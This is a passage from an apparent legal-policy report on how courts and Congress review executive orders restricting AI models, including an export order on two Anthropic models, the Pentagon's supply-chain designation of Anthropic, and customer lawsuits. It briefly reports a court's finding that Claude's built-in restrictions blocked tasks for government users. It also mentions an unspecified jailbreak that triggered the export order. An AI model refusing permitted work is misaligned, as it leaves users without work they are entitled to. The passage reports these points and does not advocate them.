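ECRA contains a much bigger obstacle in 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), which exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The two exceptions concern hearings held before the government imposes civil penalties, so they wouldn't help a company that obeyed an order and wanted a judge to lift it.

Congress has long protected export controls from judicial review under the APA. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 had already exempted the Commerce Department from such review, and that no other major export control statute did so.

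Secretary Rubio's 2025 notice called all control of cross-border trade a foreign affairs function. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) thought courts would ultimately rule on it. Whatever courts decide, Commerce doesn't need the notice to skip the APA's comment period for an export control, because ECRA's exemption already allows that.

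A company therefore can't bring an ordinary APA suit asking a judge to find the best meaning of "release". It can argue only that the order violates the Constitution or that the official acted entirely outside the statute (an ultra vires claim).

### Acting outside the statute

The best guide to ultra vires claims under ECRA is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020, Commerce put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List after finding that it used forced labor. The company disputed the finding and also argued that Commerce had no power to list companies for human rights abuses, because the threats named in the listing provision, such as weapons and terrorism, don't include such abuses.

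This was a respectable argument about the text, but because ECRA rules out APA review, the company had to show that Commerce had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit. That requires an error so extreme that the department was acting almost without jurisdiction. The judges explained that this test favors an agency even more than Chevron did, and they deferred further because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

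Commerce won largely because a catch-all provision in ECRA lets the Secretary take any other action "necessary to carry out" the statute, unless some law prohibits it. ECRA lists protecting human rights among the aims of export controls, so the court thought the listing fit easily within the statute. ECRA also mentions preventing the disruption of critical infrastructure, and government lawyers would surely cite that language and the catch-all provision to defend an AI order.

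Two other parts of the decision would hurt an AI company's case. The judges doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim, and many of the arguments against the June order are about regulations. They also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the list of threats, because Congress could pass such a bill simply to settle a dispute. A company that cited the Remote Access Security Act to show that Commerce lacked power over hosted models would probably get the same answer.

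The D.C. Circuit decided Changji before Loper Bright, but the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *NRC v. Texas* suggests that the law has not since become friendlier to challengers. Texas and a private company challenged a license to store nuclear waste in west Texas, arguing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general power to license storage didn't extend to private sites away from reactors. The Court replied that they were dressing up a typical argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim.

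An ultra vires claim succeeds only if the agency acted "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. The Court's model is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labor board put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without holding the vote the law required. The Court also quoted a lower court's description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

The argument that using a model is not an export looks a lot like Texas's argument, since both are claims that a general power doesn't extend far enough. Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority in June "plausible", and under this test Commerce may need only a plausible reading.

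A company would do better to rely on the limits in section 4817, one of the two legal grounds Mayer Brown identified in the June letter. That section forbids the Secretary from using it to control informational materials, and it requires a public comment period before the government identifies a technology. These look like the specific commands the Court has in mind. Commerce would answer that a model isn't clearly informational material. It would also point to its other ground, the regulation on foreign military intelligence, and the company would have to defeat both grounds.

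### Constitutional claims

ECRA exempts orders only from the APA, so a company can still argue that an order violates its constitutional rights. Judges decide what the Constitution means without deferring to the agency. If Commerce stopped a developer from publishing model weights, the developer could claim a prior restraint on speech, as Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program. A company that believed officials were punishing it for criticizing them could claim retaliation. A company could also argue that it had no fair chance to answer the evidence against it.

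These claims are difficult too, since no court has settled whether model weights are speech, and officials rarely admit to retaliation. But they may still be better than a statutory claim. The most natural objection to an order like the one in June is that the statute doesn't cover hosted models, but judges have less power to consider that objection than any other.

This also gives Commerce little reason to explain itself. Moloney (2025) criticizes the Entity List for poor transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. She proposes that the government give each listed party factual reasons and cite the parts of ECRA behind its national security concerns. Commerce could do the same in its letters to AI companies with little extra work, leaving out any classified details.

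### The tariff ruling

The tariff case concerned IEEPA, which has no exemption like ECRA's. In 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the statute to tax imports from nearly every country. Two groups of small businesses sued, one of them alongside 12 states. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs.

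The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Roberts, writing for the majority, gave several reasons why those words don't include a power to tax:

- IEEPA has nine verbs for what the President can do, including "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", but doesn't mention tariffs or duties. In other statutes, Congress has named tariffs expressly and limited them.
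- The government couldn't name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate trading in securities but can't tax it.
- IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, and the Constitution forbids taxing those. If "regulate" included taxes, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.
- No President had found this power in IEEPA in almost fifty years.

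In the tariff ruling, Roberts read the statute and decided what it meant, without relying on Loper Bright or asking whether the President had violated a specific prohibition. This matters for AI because the tariffs were the President's own orders. Franklin may keep such orders outside the APA, but it didn't lead the Court to accept the President's reading of the law. The opinion doesn't explain how this approach fits with the much stricter test in NRC v. Texas, so government lawyers could still argue for that test in a dispute about AI.

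### Major questions

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Court had used it to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million workers and President Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt. In each case the words of the statute could have covered the policy, but the Court doubted that Congress would grant so much power in such vague terms.

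Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of the opinion, so it isn't binding. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, wrote that the ordinary tools for reading a statute were enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) quotes her remark that the case needed "no major-questions thumb on the interpretive scales".

The government had asked for an exception for emergency statutes, which exist to give the President room to handle unforeseen events. Roberts rejected that argument, which is close to Posner's case for deference. He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis. He was also troubled that a President could gain the power through a declaration that the government considered unreviewable, and that Congress could stop him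 only with a veto-proof majority. In his view, Congress has good reason to speak clearly when so much power is at stake.

In the main dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued for a different exception. He pointed out that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. Congress has written such statutes broadly since the founding, because it can't predict what other countries will do and wants to give the President flexibility, so a judge who demands extra clarity is likely to misread what Congress wanted. Kavanaugh said courts should read these statutes as written, without a "thumb on the scale" against the President.

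This argument seems stronger for an AI order than it was for tariffs. Roberts answered that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to tax, and he left open how he would treat other powers that affect foreign affairs. Blocking a foreign hacking group's access to a model is much closer to the President's own responsibilities than taxing imports from Canada. But export controls regulate foreign trade, which the Constitution also assigns to Congress.

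The votes on an AI safety order are hard to predict. Three justices would keep the major questions doctrine out of foreign affairs, and three others think it is at best unnecessary. Gorsuch complained that Kagan and her colleagues read broad statutes generously when Biden used them for student loans and vaccines, but strictly in the tariff case. If he is right, they might also read a statute generously when it is used to support an AI safety order.

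### The power to block and prohibit

The ruling leaves in place the powers that officials would most want in an AI emergency. Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA's verbs allow. He cited two of President Clinton's orders, one against diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and one against dealing with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. He declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

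In the tariff case, the government argued that IEEPA's power to prohibit imports must include the smaller power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts replied that tariffs are different "in kind, not degree", because they raise money. The President can therefore still use IEEPA to freeze a foreign attacker's bank account or forbid an American cloud company to rent servers to the attacker, if the order meets the statute's other conditions. But he couldn't use it to charge foreign users of American AI models a fee, even though a fee is milder than a ban.

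### Deference on the facts

A company can win on what a statute means and still lose because of the government's account of the facts. In the June dispute, whether answering a prompt counts as an export was a question of law, whether the jailbreak was dangerous was a question of fact, and whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown was mostly a question of policy.

Judges have long been reluctant to overrule the executive on national security facts. Huang (2026) traces this reluctance to the belief that the executive is constitutionally and practically better equipped to handle urgent threats. Huang adds that agencies such as OFAC have also used this deference to get broad readings of their statutes. Soon after Loper Bright, Just Security's *Foreign Affairs Deference After Chevron* predicted that the decision would cause "ripples" more than "waves" in national security cases. Given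 the Tornado Cash and tariff rulings, that prediction now looks like an underestimate on questions of law, but it still looks about right on questions of fact.

Anthropic's tests, in which weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable, might therefore have counted for less in court than in public. If an official had sworn that classified intelligence showed a serious threat, few judges would have trusted the company's tests over that statement.

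Deference on facts has limits, though. *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which Kavanaugh's dissent discusses, concerned an American the military had detained for fighting with the Taliban. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress had authorized such detention when it authorized force after September 11, although the statute didn't mention detention. But the Court also held that Hamdi must get a fair chance to dispute the facts. A company has less at stake than a prisoner, but it could ask for a similar chance.

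A judge can also see some weaknesses in an order without classified information. For example, the June order left every American free to use a jailbreak that officials considered too dangerous for foreigners.

### Which AI restrictions are most exposed

An order under the Defense Production Act to switch off an American company's model would be the easiest to overturn. If Commerce issued it, the company could sue under the APA, because the Defense Production Act has no exemption from judicial review like ECRA's. A judge would decide independently whether stopping a model counts as allocating it. The government would have trouble calling the order a foreign affairs measure if the company and its users were all American. All six justices who have joined major questions decisions could apply the doctrine. However, Kavanaugh would also exempt national security statutes, and the government would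 certainly describe the Defense Production Act as one.

The government would have one good textual argument. Roberts contrasted IEEPA with a trade statute that lets the President take whatever action "he deems necessary", and the Defense Production Act has similar wording. Loper Bright also requires judges to respect this kind of discretion. But the wording lets the President decide how to allocate, without letting him decide what "allocate" means.

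Freezing the money of a named foreign hacker under IEEPA is legally safe, since the statute plainly covers it and judges will rarely question the evidence. Treating an American model as foreign property, or listing a piece of software as if it were a person, would be much riskier because the government would need an unusual reading of the statute and could no longer expect courts to defer to it.

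An export-control letter like the one in June is less vulnerable to legal challenge than the Defense Production Act order or the bolder uses of IEEPA, even though its legal theory may be no better. Commerce could be wrong about the best meaning of "release" and still win, because a court might never decide that question. NRC v. Texas binds courts in California, where Anthropic is based, though the D.C. Circuit's decision in Changji does not.

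Officials will be safer in court if they claim less power, whichever statute they choose. The major questions doctrine depends partly on how much authority the government says it has, not just on how it has used that authority so far. Suspending two models for 18 days is a small action compared with tariffs that the government valued in the trillions of dollars. But if every foreign use of a hosted model is an export, Commerce could shut down any U.S. AI service with foreign customers, and a challenger would ask the judge to consider that whole power. An order limited to accounts that officials have linked to a foreign military would give the challenger much less to attack.

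## Whether court review comes soon enough to matter

Even a company with a strong legal case needs a judge to rule while the order is doing harm. The Commerce Department's export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, 2026, and Commerce lifted it 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

### How long challenges have taken

The table shows the number of days from an executive action to the first court ruling against it, and then to the end of the dispute or its latest stage. The Anthropic lawsuit dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and from the courts' opinions.

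| Executive action | First ruling against it | Days | Resolution | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat bans, September 18, 2020 | September 19, 2020 | 1 | President Biden revoked the underlying order on June 9, 2021 | 264 |
| TikTok bans, September 18, 2020 | September 27, 2020 | 9 | Biden revoked the underlying order on June 9, 2021 | 264 |
| Tornado Cash listing, August 8, 2022 | November 26, 2024 | 841 | Final judgment for the users on April 28, 2025 | 994 |
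| First IEEPA tariffs, February 1, 2025 | May 28, 2025 | 116 | Supreme Court ruling on February 20, 2026 | 384 |
| Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic under section 3252, February 27, 2026 | March 26, 2026 | 27 | Trial court's final judgment on August 27, 2026; appeal pending | 181 |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a second statute, March 3, 2026 | None | – | D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, 2026; rehearing request pending | 206 |
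| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | None | – | Commerce lifted it on June 30, 2026 | 18 |

The WeChat and TikTok rulings came quickly because Commerce announced the bans before they took effect, and both apps stayed online throughout. WeChat users had sued in August, soon after Trump signed the order behind the WeChat ban, so the judge had already heard much of the argument when Commerce published the details.

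The Tornado Cash listing took effect at once. The users who sued asked for a final ruling, not an emergency one, and lost in the trial court, so they had to wait for an appeal.

The Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, ruled against the tariffs after less than four months. But an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine more months. Importers could at least seek refunds, but a company that loses access to an AI model can't recover the weeks it lost.

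Anthropic's case against the Pentagon moved fast by ordinary standards. The company sued on March 9, the judge scheduled a conference for the next day, and she granted an injunction 17 days after the suit began. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on Monday, June 15, and the case had moved at the same speed, the company would have won an injunction on July 2, two days after Commerce lifted the controls. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order sooner, but many judges would hesitate to lift a national security restriction after a day or two of argument.

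The case for starting with existing powers assumes that officials or judges can undo a mistaken order before it does lasting damage. Officials lifted the June order fairly quickly. But judges are unlikely to undo an order in its first two or three weeks unless the government announces it in advance, which it would rarely want to do in an emergency.

A quick ruling can also cause permanent harm if it lets a developer publish a model's weights before the government can appeal. Judges can reduce this risk by delaying the effect of their orders for a few days.

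### The Pentagon's two cases against Anthropic

The supply chain dispute is the most complete test so far of how courts treat a sudden national security action against an AI company. It began when Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no military contractor could do business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

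Agencies began to comply that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The court (2026) had pointed out in March that the President's ban was so broad it would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

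The legal justification came afterwards. A senior Pentagon official finished a four-page memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. It relied on two statutes, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged this designation before Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco.
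- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude a supplier because "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Only the D.C. Circuit can review such an exclusion, and the company has 60 days to ask.

On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Anthropic would win, and they were right in one of the two courts. Section 3252 bars judicial review when the government limits disclosure of its reasons on security grounds, but they pointed out that Hegseth had already published his reasons. They also noted that no American company was known to have received such a designation before.

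On March 26, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction because she found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had retaliated against its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal. Lin (2026) wrote that the injunction only restored the status quo and left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI provider by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, so the injunction stayed in force for the next five months.

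Lin's final ruling on August 27 went further. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because the official who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to a new contract. She concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

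Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. Katsas thought this gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

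Katsas decided that a company can "manipulate" a product without any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the same statute as aimed at deliberate, deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk just by enforcing a contract term that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the split. One uses the word "adversary", which doesn't obviously describe an American company in a contract dispute, while the other uses "person", which does. But the wording can't explain why the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Such a refusal is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut off Anthropic's unrelated business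 with contractors, but the exclusion the D.C. Circuit was reviewing didn't extend to that business.

Their disagreement about timing matters most for an AI emergency. Lin held that the government had shown no urgency and so should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Katsas was satisfied that the Pentagon had told the company promptly and let it respond afterwards, which the 2018 statute allows when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. If other courts follow Katsas, officials could restrict a model first and hear the company's objections later, as long as a statute allowed it and they could point to real urgency.

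Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court hadn't decided by November 20. The government's appeal in the Ninth Circuit was still open in October.

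Anthropic has won in one court but still carries the supply chain risk label. About a week after Lin's final ruling, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, challenged the June export order by suing the government on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, who couldn't do their jobs without Anthropic's models.

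Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA. It asked the judge to cancel the order and to block its enforcement during the case. It called the harm "existential" because AI was advancing so fast that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained". The APA claim had an obvious problem because ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary APA review.

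Legion first had to show that it could sue over an order addressed to another company. A plaintiff has standing in federal court if it has suffered a real injury, the defendant caused it, and a ruling would probably fix it. Legion's injury was clear, since it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), and lost access because of the order.

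The government could have replied that Anthropic had chosen to switch the models off for everyone and might not switch them back on if Legion won. This reply seems weak, because Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude only foreigners and plainly wanted its customers back. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge rules that applied to carmakers, because the producers would predictably sell more fuel without the rules. A software company that can predict when its supplier will restore a product has a similar argument.

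Customers' lawsuits can matter a great deal when the company under an order would rather negotiate than sue. Users, not the companies or developers, brought the successful WeChat and Tornado Cash cases.

### Mootness

Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. Legion then no longer needed an emergency order, and the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case becomes moot when a ruling can no longer give the challenger any useful remedy. Legion probably couldn't avoid dismissal by asking for money damages, because the APA, which lets people challenge unlawful federal orders, doesn't provide them.

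Two exceptions might help a company in Legion's position. Under the first, the government can't end a lawsuit just by pausing the conduct that caused it. It has to make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct isn't reasonably likely to happen again. Lin applied this rule against the Pentagon, which had stopped enforcing its measures because of her injunction but still defended them and wouldn't agree to a permanent ban on them.

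*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) would help Legion more. The FBI had taken an American off the No Fly List and said it wouldn't put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this didn't make his case moot, because the government might do the same thing again for the same reasons. Lutnick's withdrawal of the June controls similarly rested on the risks at that moment and didn't concede that the order had been unlawful.

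The other exception covers actions that end too quickly for courts to review but are likely to affect the same challenger again. An 18-day order is short enough. Legion would have more trouble showing that officials were likely to cut it off again, since Anthropic had fixed the flaw and agreed to work with the government on future releases.

Even if Legion met one of these exceptions, it could win only a declaration that the order was illegal or a ban on repeating it. Either would help the next company that received a letter, but Legion would have to pay for a long lawsuit after its own problem had ended.

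### Who benefits from a ruling

A customer's win in court may not protect anyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. People can still bring a class action, but a judge has to approve the class, which can take time.

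The decision makes little difference if the company under an order sues. Anthropic could get complete relief only if the government stopped enforcing the order against it, which would benefit all its customers. But if Legion had won an injunction, the judge might have ordered the government only to let Anthropic serve Legion, leaving every other customer cut off. Anthropic could have served Legion alone, since Commerce let it provide Mythos to a list of approved organizations.

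Challengers can get around much of this problem by asking the judge to vacate the agency's action. Under the APA, courts must "set aside" unlawful agency actions, and many judges read this as a power to cancel them completely. When Lin vacated Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, every military contractor was free to deal with the company, even though none had joined the lawsuit. In *CASA*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether the APA allows this remedy, so the government may still persuade it to narrow vacatur too.

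Vacatur also has gaps. It doesn't apply to the President's own directives, because the President isn't an agency under the APA, so Lin added an injunction to stop agencies from carrying out Trump's. The more serious gap for AI is that ECRA's exemption probably rules out vacatur of an export control order under the APA. A customer challenging a letter like the one in June would then have to ask for an injunction, and *CASA* would probably limit who benefited.

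Judges can also find an action unlawful and leave it in force while the agency corrects its mistakes. Lin cited three cases in which the D.C. Circuit did this after finding only procedural errors. She refused to do the same because the Pentagon had made more serious errors and had not shown that five months without the designation caused any harm. She also mentioned a case in which the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental decision in place because canceling it could have caused regional blackouts. Officials who had restricted an AI system after an attack on the power grid would cite that case.

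### Compliance without a lawsuit

Anthropic had good reasons not to sue in June. The law on export controls strongly favors the government, a ruling would probably have come too late, and Lutnick could lift the order at any time. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperating with the government might get companies faster and better results than suing it.

That advice fits the June case but not the supply chain dispute. Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon for almost three months before the designation without reaching an agreement, then won an injunction 17 days after suing. Negotiation seems to work when the government wants something the company can accept, such as a patch, and is less useful when it wants something the company won't give up. Anthropic may also have got better terms in June because it had shown in March that it was willing to sue, though there is no direct evidence of this.

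OpenAI's experience that month involved no compulsory order. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, set up voluntary testing and gave officials up to 30 days to review a model before release, mainly for dangerous hacking abilities. It left them to determine which models counted as "covered frontier models".

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. Instead, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had done it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

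People who favor executive action can point to this as a success. Officials got time to examine a powerful model before millions of people could use it, trusted partners could use it in the meantime, and approval took only 12 days. That is much milder than what happened to Anthropic, and close to what many advocates of pre-release testing have asked for. But officials published no findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

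The request would also have been very hard to challenge in court. The APA generally allows review only of final agency actions, meaning settled decisions with legal consequences, and a request isn't one. Even in the supply chain case, several agencies that had suspended or restricted Claude avoided part of Lin's ruling because Anthropic hadn't shown that their decisions were final.

A company can sue over an informal threat if the threat is coercive enough. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York official would have violated the First Amendment if, as the NRA alleged, she had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views. But to sue, OpenAI would have had to prove a threat and oppose the officials whose goodwill it needed for its next release. A customer would have trouble showing that the government caused the limits on OpenAI's launch, since the company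 might have imposed them anyway. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove their posts, and the Court dismissed the case because the platforms might have acted for their own reasons.

On this evidence, executive pressure is effective at getting companies to comply quickly, partly because courts have so little chance to review it. The export order made later requests more persuasive, whether or not the order was lawful. If a court had struck it down, OpenAI could have refused the government's request with less to fear. But OpenAI had to decide how to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline and Legion's lawsuit was three days old.

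## How fast Congress can act and how well its laws survive

Congress usually takes longer than the courts, but since 2001 it has passed at least four major laws within seven weeks of a crisis. The table shows the number of days from each crisis to the President's signature. The 2001 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) and Schlager Group's *USA PATRIOT Act*, and the 2008 votes come from ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008).

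| Law | Starting event | Signed | Days | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | September 11 attacks | September 18, 2001 | 7 | Senate 98–0, House 420–1 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | September 11 attacks | October 26, 2001 | 45 | Senate 98–1, House 357–66 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 |
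| CARES Act (COVID-19 relief) | National emergency declared March 13, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 14 | Senate 96–0, House by voice vote |

If Congress had moved as fast in June 2026 as it did on the CARES Act, it could have replaced the order against Anthropic with a statute four days before the Commerce Department lifted the order. But these four examples include only crises in which Congress passed a law, and in many others it passed none. The four laws also followed thousands of deaths or a threat to the whole economy. The AI incidents of June and July 2026 caused nothing comparable.

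The four laws also mostly gave the executive money or power. A law restricting AI models would take something away from rich companies, which would have good reason to lobby for delay.

### Why some laws move quickly

In each of these cases, officials had a text or a plan early. The White House gave congressional leaders a draft authorization for military force on September 12, 2001. The Justice Department had wanted many of the Patriot Act's powers for years. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed. A standby bill such as the AI Kill Switch Act could be useful even if it fails this year, because Congress could take it up again after a worse incident.

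Agreement among party leaders saves even more time. In 2001 the leaders of both houses negotiated the force authorization directly with the White House and skipped the committees. The Senate passed it on the morning of Friday, September 14, and agreed to hold no more votes until the following Wednesday, so any change in the House would have delayed the law by several days. The House passed the Senate's text that evening.

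Leaders can't always deliver the votes, though. On September 19, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, according to *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* (2008), a bulletin for House members. The Bush administration and Democratic leaders agreed on a bill, but the House rejected it on September 29 by 205 to 228. The Dow Jones index fell 777.68 points that day, its largest one-day point loss at the time, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). The Senate added more deposit insurance and some tax breaks, and the House passed the new version on October 3.

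The falling market pushed legislators to support the rescue. After an AI incident, a falling market might instead discourage them from restricting AI, since the prospect of restrictions could itself lead investors to sell AI companies' shares.

Congress also saves time by adding new text to a bill already partway through the process. It passed the 2008 financial rescue in a bill on insurance for mental health care, and the CARES Act in one on taxing health plans. An AI restriction could go into the annual defense bill or the spending bill that Congress needs to pass by December 11.

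### The terms of hurried laws

Congress acted quickly but still refused some of what the administration asked for. Senate leaders narrowed President Bush's draft of the force authorization and apparently rejected a late attempt to extend it to the United States itself. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, recalled in 2005 that the administration had asked to add the words "in the United States" minutes before the vote. The request doesn't appear in the official record.

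But the House also voted down a proposal to make the President report every 60 days, and the authorization has no expiry date. The administration later cited it as authority for electronic surveillance without orders from the special court that normally approves such surveillance.

Congress later made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent. During the first renewal debate in 2005, critics complained that the powers to demand business records were too broad, while supporters replied that nobody had shown any abuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Renews 16 Provisions of the Patriot Act*. In 2013, leaks by the contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress banned that practice in 2015, almost fourteen years after passing the Patriot Act.

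Congress kept more control in 2008. Paulson's short draft would have barred courts from reviewing his decisions, but Congress restored limited review. It also released the money in stages. Under the bill described in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), the Treasury would get $250 billion immediately and another $100 billion when the President certified the need. The law's definitions were still loose enough for the Bush administration to lend some of the money to General Motors and Chrysler that December, after a separate rescue for carmakers had failed in the Senate.

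The CARES Act paid expanded unemployment benefits with few checks on who was applying. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that the pandemic unemployment programs lost at least $100 billion to fraud.

An AI law written in two weeks would probably have similar flaws, especially in how it defined a dangerous model. The 2008 law suggests that two weeks is long enough to add court review and some limits on the first use of a power. An expiry date would help too, but the Patriot Act shows that Congress may renew a power before anyone knows how officials have used it.

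### The TikTok statute

The closest comparison to an AI restriction is the law Congress passed against TikTok. After judges blocked the bans President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2020, the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the executive branch. Officials decided its offer wouldn't remove the security risk.

House members introduced the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in March 2024, and the House passed it by 352 to 65 on March 13. It then stalled in the Senate, so House leaders added a revised version, which gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok, to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day. The bill became law about seven weeks after its introduction, but three years and eight months after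 Trump's first order.

The Act makes it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to "distribute, maintain, or update" an app that a foreign adversary controls. Congress named TikTok and ByteDance directly. After public notice and a report to Congress, the President can add other apps with more than a million monthly users by finding that they pose a significant threat to national security. The ban takes effect after 270 days unless the owner sells the app in a way that ends the adversary's control.

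These are largely the same services that Trump tried to cut off with his 2020 orders. The new law didn't depend on IEEPA, so TikTok could no longer use IEEPA's exception for informational materials, which had defeated those orders. TikTok had to argue instead that the law was unconstitutional.

### TikTok v. Garland

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act in December 2024. The Supreme Court agreed on December 18 to hear the case, heard argument on January 10, 2025, and ruled unanimously for the government on January 17, two days before the ban was due to start. The courts could finish in time because Congress had delayed the ban for 270 days. If a law required an AI model to be shut down on the day it passed, the courts would not have time to rule before the shutdown.

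In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, then considered how strictly to judge the Act. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices thought the Act was content-neutral because its purpose was to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever they said or watched.

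They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and didn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had better ways to spy. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and that the law let TikTok stay open by changing owners.

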